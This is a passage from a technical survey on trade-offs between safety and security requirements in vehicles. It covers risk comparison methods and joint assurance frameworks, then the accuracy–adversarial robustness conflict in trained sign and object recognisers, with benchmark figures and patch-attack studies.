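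### Comparing the two risks

If no redesign, mode or extra layer resolves the conflict, engineers have to compare the risk of relaxing the safety requirement with the risk of relaxing the security requirement. The HARA rates severity, exposure and controllability, while the TARA rates impact and attack feasibility. Severity and the safety part of impact match well, since a broken leg is equally bad whether a fault or an attacker caused it. It is harder to compare how often the two kinds of harm will occur.

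For accidents, the harm to expect in a year is roughly

failures per year × average harm per failure

For attacks it is

attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed × average harm per success

The second formula has no term for attack feasibility. When an attack takes less effort, there tend to be more attempts and more successes, but the number of attempts also depends on how many people want to attack.

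Engineers can easily mistake an attack's feasibility for its likelihood. For the positioning unit, Skoglund and colleagues followed the first working draft of ISO/SAE 21434 and gave an attack a total of 24 points for the time, expertise, equipment and other resources it would need. Their table then lists the attack's likelihood as "Unlikely", although the points measure only how difficult the attack is.

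The number of attempts may also depend on the consequences. Suppose a criminal group could disable the brakes of a certain van and demand money from its maker, and that developing the attack would cost 100,000 euros. With 500 such vans on the road, the group might expect a ransom of 50,000 euros and decide against it, but with 500,000 it might expect 5 million euros and go ahead. The attack needs the same time, expertise and equipment in both cases, so its feasibility rating is the same. The larger fleet carries more than 1,000 times the risk, because an attack could harm 1,000 times as many people and is also more likely. A safety engineer who treats likelihood as fixed would count only the increase in harm and so underestimate the risk.

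Not all attackers respond this way. A teenager who hacks cars for fun might avoid an attack that could kill someone. Without knowing who the attackers are, engineers cannot be sure whether worse consequences make an attack more or less likely.

Attackers also respond to defences. Closing one way into a car may lead them to try another, whereas repairing one worn part does not make other parts wear out faster. A security measure can therefore help less than it appears to when engineers consider only the attack it blocks.

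### A comparison without an attack probability

Johnson and Kelly think that the uncertainty is too great for a single meaningful measure of risk, but that engineers can still use probabilities in a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a conclusion depends on an uncertain number.

The brake message shows how this could work, with invented figures. If the safety team accepts 22 milliseconds instead of 20, a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 7 centimetres further before its brakes respond. Suppose this leads to 0.1 additional serious injuries a year across all cars of the model. A successful attack on unauthenticated brakes would cause 50, and authentication would prevent it. If p is the chance of such an attack in a given year, authentication prevents more injuries than it causes when

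50 × p > 0.1, or p > 1/500

The engineers now only need to judge whether p is above or below 1 in 500. If the security team thinks p is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5, the whole range is above the threshold and authentication is the better choice. If the range is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10, it spans the threshold, so the comparison can't decide between the options and the engineers should investigate p further.

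The method requires a figure for the loss of safety and an estimate of the harm from an attack, but a HARA and a TARA provide only classes. It also counts all injuries equally, although some people would think it worse for a carmaker to cause an injury through its own design than to fail to prevent one caused by a criminal.

### One matrix for both risks

Some researchers put safety and security on one scale instead. Li and colleagues developed such a method for connected cars in 2024. They first use an extended form of STPA to find the ways in which a component could fail or an attacker could interfere with it. Purely accidental failures then go through an ordinary HARA. For attacks, the engineers rate three things:

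- **Controllability (C)**, from 0 to 3, as in the HARA.
- **Severity (S)**, from 0 to 3. The engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact separately and take the highest.
- **Attack feasibility (F)**, from 1 to 5, based on points for the resources an attacker needs.

A table converts each combination into a risk level. It is equivalent to the formula

level = C + S + F − 2

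with negative results counted as 0 and anything above 7 treated as beyond what is normally acceptable. A second table converts the level into both an ASIL and a security risk level from 1 to 5. Level 1 corresponds to ordinary quality management, levels 2 and 3 to ASIL A, 4 and 5 to B, 6 to C, and 7 to D.

Li and colleagues tried the method on the automatic emergency braking system of their experimental vehicle, which detects obstacles with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). They considered what could make the car brake when the obstacle ahead is still at a safe distance. Such braking could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. They rated the safety, financial and operational impacts as 2 and the privacy impact as 0, so the severity is 2. They rated controllability as 3 because the driver could hardly control the car in that situation.

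They then rated four attacks, giving more points to more demanding ones:

| Attack | Time | Knowledge | Expertise | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send forged commands to the brake controller | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Flood the brake controller's network | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Send false laser echoes to the lidar | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Blind the lidar with strong light | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

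To forge brake commands, for example, an attacker near the car connects to its Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, takes over the unit that handles outside communication, works out how its software operates, and sends commands through the car's internal gateway. Li and colleagues assumed that an expert with a laptop and some non-public information could do this within a week.

All four totals fall between 14 and 19, which is medium feasibility, scored as 3. The level is therefore 3 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 6, which corresponds to ASIL C and security risk level 4.

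The result is sensitive to the ratings. If forging brake commands took three months instead of a week, the total would rise to 24, the feasibility would fall to 2, and the result for that attack would be ASIL B. The rating of 2 for expertise in the false-echo attack looks like a mistake, because the published scale allows only 0, 3, 6 and 8. Changing it to 3 would not affect the result, but changing it to 0 would make the attack count as easier and the result ASIL D.

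The case study also identified six conflicts. In all of them, security measures such as encryption, authentication and intrusion detection conflict with limits on delay. Li and colleagues conclude that the design has to balance the two, but they do not use the matrix to settle any of the six. To do that, engineers would need to know how much each measure raises one risk and lowers the other, and Li and colleagues leave quantifying the effect of countermeasures to future work.

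### Objections to a shared matrix

Johnson and Kelly had objected to such scales five years earlier, arguing that a "one-size-fits-all" measure of safety and security risk discards too much information about uncertainty. In the braking example, a 3 for controllability depends on what drivers can do in a sudden stop, which researchers can study in a simulator, but a 3 for feasibility depends on a guess about how long an unknown expert would need. Once the engineers have added the two numbers, nobody can see that one is much less certain than the other.

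The matrix also changes what an ASIL means. An ordinary HARA grades a failure without considering how likely the failure is. The matrix replaces exposure, which describes the situations a car meets, with feasibility, which describes the cause of the failure. An ordinary HARA of unintended braking could also give ASIL C, with a severity of 2, an exposure of 4 and a controllability of 3. The two ASIL C ratings look like equal risks, but only the one from the matrix depends on how easily somebody could cause the failure.

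A reason to leave exposure out is that an attacker can wait until the car is on a motorway, whereas accidents happen in whatever situation the car is in. Li and colleagues do not give this reason, and it does not apply to attackers who cannot choose when to attack.

Because the formula uses the highest of the four impact ratings, it can give ASIL D, the highest safety grade, to an attack that injures nobody. Suppose an attacker could copy a driver's location history with medium effort, the privacy impact is 3, and the driver cannot prevent it. The formula gives 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7, which corresponds to ASIL D.

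Li and colleagues describe their matrix as "only used as a reference", accept that different teams may reach different results, and allow each team to modify it. They also see an advantage in having both disciplines apply the same criteria, because this brings the two into closer contact. These points justify the matrix better as an aid to discussion than as a way to settle disputes, because a team that modifies the matrix can also change which requirement takes priority.

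Rejecting the matrix also has a drawback. Johnson and Kelly want a more nuanced way to reason about risk that tracks uncertainty, but someone still has to choose one design. Engineers who refuse to put the two risks on a common scale still compare them when they choose, but less openly.

### Accepting what remains

Whatever the engineers choose, some risk remains, and safety and security have different rules for accepting it. In the United Kingdom, according to Menon and Vidalis, developers must reduce safety risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must take each further measure unless they can show it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Security law requires operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and within the law each organisation decides how much risk to accept. A safety engineer and a security engineer could therefore disagree about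 whether to accept a remaining risk even if they agree on its size.

Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist in safety or security has the overview or the authority to judge effects on the other discipline, and they warn that people who know little about a subject tend to be overconfident about it. This suggests giving the decision to someone responsible for both, though many organisations may not have such a person. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), lists unclear responsibilities and inadequate processes for accepting risk among the obstacles to coordinating the two disciplines.

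### Separate teams that meet at set points

Johnson and Kelly's own proposal is about how safety and security teams work together. They reject complete separation because the teams then find conflicts too late. They also reject a single merged process. Merged methods often require long joint workshops, and security teams tend to be small, so they may not be able to attend every meeting. Each discipline also needs detailed knowledge that the other lacks.

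Their Safety-Security Assurance Framework keeps the two teams apart but has them meet at synchronisation points, where they exchange specified information. To give both teams a common language, Johnson and Kelly took a set of principles for safety software and rewrote them for security:

- Engineers define security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities.
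- They preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
- They satisfy the requirements.
- They identify and mitigate vulnerabilities that the software's behaviour introduces.
- They establish as much confidence in all this as the software's contribution to risk demands.

Because the safety principles have the same form, both teams can build their assurance cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure) to the same pattern and link the matching parts. If the security team records a new vulnerability, the safety team can follow the links to find the hazards it could affect and the parts of the safety argument to review.

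In the brake project, the teams might meet once they have set their goals and again once the security team has chosen a form of authentication. At the second meeting, the security team would have to report that its choice takes 5 milliseconds, and the safety team would have to report that only 3 are available. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues describe such meetings as the place to make trade-off decisions and recommend holding them when the design is reasonably stable. The framework would reveal the conflict in time, but the teams would still need one of the five ways to settle it.

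Sharing information can itself cause a conflict. A safety case is supposed to be open so that others can check it, but Johnson and Kelly point out that it also shows attackers the system's weaknesses, so their framework includes steps to restrict what the teams share. They conclude that trade-offs alone cannot resolve conflicts between safety and security, because an intelligent attacker exploits whatever the engineers decide.

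### Evidence from practice

Skoglund and colleagues studied a positioning unit that combines satellite navigation with correction data from the internet and measurements of the car's own motion. They analysed it as part of an imagined motorway autopilot that may activate only on certified roads. The HARA turned this restriction into a safety goal with ASIL D, because the autopilot could cause a head-on collision elsewhere. The TARA produced a cybersecurity goal that refers to the safety goal and requires protection against tampering with the data it depends on.

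Placing both goals side by side showed that the safety goal depended on the cybersecurity goal. Apart from this, Skoglund and colleagues found little overlap between the disciplines during design. Doing the two analyses together saved no work, but it lowered the risk of overlooking something. They found much more overlap in testing, where both teams could use the same environments and many of the same techniques. For instance, engineers who deliberately introduce faults to test safety can introduce attacks in a similar way.

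These findings come mostly from modelling the development process for one component under an early draft of the security standard. Skoglund and colleagues did not measure hours saved or problems caught. They also write that their joint risk analysis did not include an analysis of trade-offs, so the case provides no evidence on how to settle a conflict.

Gleirscher and colleagues' study of industrial robots is mainly a list of open problems. In 2020, they knew of no published research specifically on the security of collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. One of these problems is what a factory should do when a security flaw that may affect safety becomes public before the vendor has a patch. Stopping the robots costs money, but keeping them running may endanger workers. Gleirscher and colleagues say organisations are rarely equipped to judge such situations quickly.

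Johnson partially evaluated the framework in her thesis, using case studies that included an insulin pump and the principles for assessing nuclear safety and security. She found that it had "some utility" for modelling how the two disciplines affect each other and for finding organisational gaps. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, extends the framework into guidance for practitioners on building a joint assurance case, on which little guidance existed before. The club's working group is still writing the guidance that matters most for comparing risks, on how to evaluate risk where safety and security meet (*Security Informed Safety Working Group*).

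*Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), published by the UK government, states that there had been no examples of tools or practices for integrating safety and human factors with the defence ministry's approach to security. The government's defence laboratory therefore paid a supplier to adapt an open-source tool and try it on software for tracking drone deliveries. In about a week of work, the supplier produced 57 requirements, including 8 on security and 23 on human factors and safety.

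The laboratory checked the requirements against a list of topics they should have covered. Coverage was 100% for organisation, 69% for equipment, about half for training, personnel, information and logistics, and zero for military concepts and doctrine. The advisory attributes the gaps partly to limited access to defence expertise and poor time management. Some requirements, such as one for the drone itself to detect false satellite signals, were outside the project's scope. The trial tested whether a team could gather the requirements in one place, and did not measure how well the team settled conflicts between them.

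None of these studies compares the outcomes of different procedures. A good test would give similar projects to several teams, have some merge their analyses and others meet at set points, and measure the missed conflicts, the cost of late changes and the harm after release. Without such a test, nobody knows whether a shared matrix leads to better decisions than an argument between two experienced engineers, or whether set meetings prevent more accidents than a merged team would. Companies choosing a procedure must therefore rely on its logic and a few case studies, most of them written by the people who proposed the procedure.

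## How accuracy and adversarial robustness conflict in a trained model

To resolve a conflict between two requirements, engineers need to know how much meeting one compromises the other. They can measure this in milliseconds for the brake message, but for the stop-sign recogniser they need to understand how adversarial training changes a model, and whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable or due only to the limits of current methods.

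### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights, θ, that make a model's average loss small. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training minimises a different average:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The part in square brackets is the greatest loss an attacker can cause on one picture without exceeding the limit ε. The developers choose the weights that minimize the average of this loss over all the pictures.

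Nobody can find the exact worst case for a large network, so training programs approximate it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical procedure. The program starts from a small random change to the picture and works out whether raising or lowering each brightness value would increase the loss. It then moves each value 2 steps in that direction, keeping it within 8 steps of the original. After ten rounds, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. A training step then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

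One might expect the extra work to improve ordinary accuracy too, since the model sees more varied and more difficult examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that it can when training pictures are scarce, especially for handwritten digits. With more pictures the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. They got these results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck":

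| Limit ε | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 92.2%, so adversarial training at the largest attack limit more than doubled the errors on unaltered pictures while raising robust accuracy from zero to 42%. Training on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered pictures gave 84.7% clean accuracy and 37.6% robust accuracy, which is a different compromise but does not remove the conflict. On handwritten digits, however, adversarial training at the mildest attack limit did not reduce clean accuracy, so the loss depends on the task.

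### Two kinds of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a model under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any interference. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes, so an attacker can push them across. In the earlier test of 1,000 pictures, the recogniser got 20 wrong and testers found a harmful change for another 380. The natural error was therefore 2%, the boundary error at least 38%, and their sum, the robust error, at least 40%.

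The equation holds for every model by definition, but it does not establish whether reducing one part increases the other. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where it does. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly has to change its answer at every edge. Every point is within ε of an edge, so an attacker can always cause an error, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but an attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

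Their training method, TRADES, gives each of the two parts its own term in the loss. One term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and the other penalises any difference between the model's answers on an input and on its worst permitted alteration. Developers set the relative weight of the terms. By varying it, the developers of the stop-sign recogniser could train and measure a range of models instead of two, but the method doesn't tell them which weight to choose.

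### A task on which no model can be both

Tsipras and colleagues built an example that is less artificial than the striped line and shows why a model would learn to rely on evidence an attacker can forge.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first feature of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts y barely better than a coin toss. But the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time. A model trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features combined and largely ignore the first feature.

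Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 is too small to change its sign. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which gives these features the same distribution they would have if the label were the opposite. A classifier that uses only their average is then right about 0.1% of the time.

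Tsipras and colleagues prove that the problem affects every classifier, however complex. If the first feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate, not a change to the picture), then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

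Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 clean inputs, the first feature is wrong on 500, where it contradicts the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make at most 100 errors, so it must follow the weak features on at least 400 of those 500 inputs, or 80%. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label, so they contradict the first feature on the 9,500 inputs where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these contradictions from the clean ones, so it again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 1,900 of these inputs right. It also gets the other 500 wrong, because all the features point to the wrong label and a classifier that answered against all of them would do very badly on clean inputs. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%.

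In this task, each extra point of clean accuracy sharply lowers the bound on robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the first feature alone. At 96% clean accuracy, the bound falls to 76%. More data would not raise the bound, because it comes from the task itself.

A line of research that began with Ilyas and colleagues attributes the conflict to features that predict the label well but that small changes to the input can reverse. In a picture of a stop sign, these weak features might be faint regularities across thousands of pixels, while the strong feature might be the octagon and the lettering. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists such features among the main explanations and describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

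The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness conflict on some tasks, and newer work has added others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one family of simplified models and bell-shaped data, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case where it loses none. Determining whether photographs of road signs resemble any of these tasks requires examining the photographs.

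### The case against an unavoidable conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared each picture in four standard collections with the most similar picture that had a different label. In CIFAR-10, even the closest such pair differed by 0.212 in at least one value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 brightness steps out of 255. Attacks are usually limited to 8 steps. The other three collections had similar margins once the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

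If classes are that far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class of the picture nearest to its input. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 figures, r is 27 steps, more than three times as far as the attacker may move a picture.

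This doesn't contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues. Their weak features come from overlapping bell curves, so inputs with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close together, and the proof of Yang and colleagues does not apply to such data.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from training methods and is not inherent. In their experiments, robust training methods produced models that did much better on the training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

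The argument has two weak points. First, Yang and colleagues measured distances between the pictures they had, and they acknowledge that rarer pictures from different classes may lie closer together. Second, the proof constructs its classifier using every picture that could belong to each class, so it does not show that anyone can train such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) develops the second point by describing a family of tasks on which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm learns to classify clean inputs perfectly. It argues that learning to classify robustly on these tasks still takes more data.

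Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, take up Nakkiran's argument that the conflict arises because models are too simple. They prove that if classifiers can draw any boundary, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to the attack limit, ε, where the ideal boundary is smooth, and to √ε where it may have corners. As ε shrinks, the two classifiers become the same.

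That is encouraging, but it concerns the position of the boundary, not the number of errors. For training on a finite set of examples, the guarantee also requires the number of examples to grow like (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of values in the input and C is between 1.5 and 3. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the formula gives a number with more than 6,000 digits. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and real pictures are far from arbitrary, but a carmaker cannot use the theorem to work out how many photographs to take.

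### Current scores on the standard benchmark

Accuracy and robustness have improved together since these arguments began. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ranks them by their best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack score if another attack has fooled the model more often. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, as of April 2026:

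| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best single model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best pair of networks, one accurate and one robust (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The best model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2018 model, so the 2018 trade-off was not a fixed limit. Much of the improvement came from data, as the developers trained the model on 300 million computer-generated images. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the top entry on RobustBench has only 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

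The table understates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the ordinary model it uses is weak. The best robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate than that one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best published ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate, so it misclassifies 0.5% of clean pictures. The best robust model misclassifies 6.3%, more than twelve times as many.

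Part of this difference comes from the better designs of the best ordinary models rather than from robustness. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy at 8/255 was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 8.5 points at 4/255. For about half the models, Bunzel used a similar design because no figure for the exact one was available. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

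Robust accuracy can also fall after publication. Bunzel reports 75.28% for one model, which would rank it first, but RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10% because a stronger attack caused more wrong answers. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. A safety team can trust a measured clean accuracy as long as the pictures stay representative, but the robust accuracy that a security team relies on is valid only until someone finds a better attack.

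### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data would finish the job. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E does not. When the researchers converted the losses to accuracies, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%.

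To find out what was special about 90%, they showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would also label only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. Their study of human judgement was small, but it suggests that some of the model's apparent lack of robustness comes from an error in the test, which marks answers wrong if they don't match the original label, even when that label no longer fits.

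Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that human level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation needed, and they argue for working on those instead of simply scaling up. Their model was still at the top of the leaderboard in April 2026, nearly two years later.

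### Object detectors and patches

The benchmark's limit on how much each pixel value can change does not describe a sticker, which also has to work from different distances and in different light. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) found that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks.

A model in a car must locate objects as well as classify them. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that earlier work on robust detectors had given "a false sense of security". Starting from a network that had already had adversarial training on a general image task helped much more than the earlier methods. Some designs still perform much worse under attack. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial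 Attacks* (2026), the detector RobustDet scores at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors against attacks that more closely resemble a sticker. During training, they place a patch at random on an object, divide the patch into 64 squares and keep the 32 to which the detector is most sensitive. On a square object, these cover about 8% of the area, close to the tenth of a sign's face in the stop-sign requirement. They also add faint changes of up to 4/255 to the whole image. Half the objects get no patch, so that the detector keeps learning to recognise ordinary ones.

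They tested the detectors on people, using a printed patch and two kinds of patterned clothing designed to hide the wearer. The scores are average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The clothing tests used computer-rendered figures, so they have a separate clean score.

| Training | Clean photographs | Printed patch | Clean rendered scenes | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
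|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes to the whole picture | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The score on clean photographs fell by 0.8 points, and the score on the rendered scenes rose. This is a much better trade-off than on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether robustness to physical attacks has to reduce clean accuracy at all.

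Their other experiments show that the results depend heavily on the limit the engineers choose. Training a detector of a different design on faint changes to the whole picture lowered its score against the printed patch from 53.9 to 29.9, so a defence against one attack made another more effective. Training on larger patches did not reliably help either, and doubling the width of the training patch produced a detector that did worse against all three attacks. A security team that asks for protection against larger patches as a precaution could end up with less protection against small ones.

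They ran these attacks on digital images, where attacks usually succeed more often than in the street, and also tested four videos of people wearing real patterned clothing. Their detector found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them. None of the tests involved road signs.

### Sign recognisers and driving models

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) reports gains in both accuracy and robustness on road signs. Its method, LAMDA, uses no altered pictures and trains the network to bring its internal representation of a sign closer to that of a written description, such as "octagonal red sign". For one network on German road signs, clean accuracy rose from 96.0% to nearly 100%. Accuracy also rose from 61.4% to 73.9% under artificial shadows, from 75.8% to 79.4%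 under projected light, and from 50.4% to 54.8% with printed patches.

These figures do not measure worst-case robustness, because the researchers computed the attacks against two other, fixed networks and then showed the same pictures to every model. Even against these patches, the improved recogniser got almost half the signs wrong. An attacker who had a copy of the LAMDA network would probably do more damage by designing patches for it. The comparison also left out adversarial training, so it cannot show which of the two methods offers the better compromise.

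Some newer cars use end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands. There is little evidence on these models. *AD²* (2026), which tests several of them against attacks on perception, notes that such robustness has had very little study in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect what it sees next. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains two driving models on disturbances inserted between their internal stages, such as tracking and planning, so limits on the size of those disturbances are hard to translate into the size of a physical attack such as a sticker.

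The most favourable result comes from a different kind of attack. *RiskStage* (2026) generates traffic scenes in which other road users behave dangerously, without altering any pixels to deceive the model. Three driving models trained on a mixture of these and ordinary scenes could achieve lower collision rates on both than models given the same amount of training on ordinary scenes alone. A larger share of dangerous scenes was not always better. The gain on ordinary scenes resembles what Tsipras and colleagues saw with small training sets, perhaps because recorded driving contains so few near-collisions. The result is only weak evidence about stickers, which disguise what the model sees, because a car that cuts in is a real danger.

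### A conflict of principle or of present method

For recognisable road signs, the evidence suggests that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current methods. Accuracy and robustness scores have risen together, classes of real images are well separated at the usual perturbation limits, and detectors already lose little accuracy when they are made robust to patch attacks. People can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so the image still contains enough information to identify the sign.

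That may not hold for every picture. A sign far down the road may fill only a few dozen pixels, and a sticker could hide most of what distinguishes it from a red advertisement. The classes may then overlap, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which case no training method would separate them. The same recogniser could therefore face a conflict of method at 20 metres and one of principle at 150 metres. Engineers could test this by applying the permitted stickers to pictures taken at each distance and asking people to identify the signs.

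If the pictures lack the information needed to meet both requirements, engineers need a sharper camera, a second source of information about the junction, or a requirement that applies only at closer range. If the training is at fault, more varied data and better methods may eventually produce a model that meets both, so it makes sense to design the car so that the manufacturer can replace the recogniser later.

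Neither answer helps an engineer who must ship this month, because proving that a better model exists does not make the available one miss fewer signs. The engineer can train models with different weightings of accuracy and robustness, test each on ordinary signs and against attacks designed for that model, and see whether any meets both limits. In the stop-sign project none does, so the conflict is real for this release, even if a better model is possible in principle.

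## Whether the procedures work when the conflict lies in a trained model

Redesign, separate operating modes, a fixed priority, extra layers of protection and a comparison of risks can all settle a conflict over a brake message. Whether they can also settle a conflict inside a trained recogniser depends on six assumptions, which hold fairly well for conventional parts:

1. Engineers can write each requirement as a condition to test on the component.
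2. They can see the conflict before they build the component.
3. They can rank the two risks.
4. They can change one property with a bounded effect on the other.
5. Their evidence for one property survives the change.
6. The settlement stays valid in operation, despite retraining and new attacks.

This section uses two stop-sign recognisers as its example. The figures are invented, and rounder than the earlier ones to keep the arithmetic simple. A miss means the recogniser fails to report the sign in time for the car to stop.

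| | Ordinary signs missed | Attacked signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 60% |
| Model B | 3% | 20% |
| Limit | 2% | 25% |

Model A breaks the security limit and Model B breaks the safety limit.

### Writing each requirement as a test

The requirement that brakes respond within 20 milliseconds needs little explanation. The requirement that the recogniser miss no more than 2% of ordinary signs needs more, although it looks just as definite, because somebody has to decide what counts as a sign and justify the 2% limit.

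*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the research on such requirements and concludes that fully specifying a learned component is impractical. Concepts like "pedestrian" have no exact definition, and the people who label training pictures apply their own. In one experiment the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. Stop signs are easier to define than web pages, but some are half hidden, faded or turned away from the road. If labellers disagree about one picture in fifty, their disagreement equals the 2% limit.

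Labelling instructions are requirements too, since they shape what the model learns. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of automotive perception, found that companies define these instructions poorly and have little guidance on how to improve them.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles, assumes engineers have already derived limits on the AI component's error rates from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to the paper, they have not done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver when necessary.

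*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how the procedures could work for a trained model. Its example is a learned detector that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots are still the main protection, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows about once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis gave the detector a share of this allowance. Pai adjusts that share for an average of two signs per flight and arrives at a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

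The detector does not have to find the sign in every image. It receives 12 images during the approach, a number that follows from the aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign only if the detector fails on 7 or more. If p is the chance of failure on one image, and the images are independent, the requirement is

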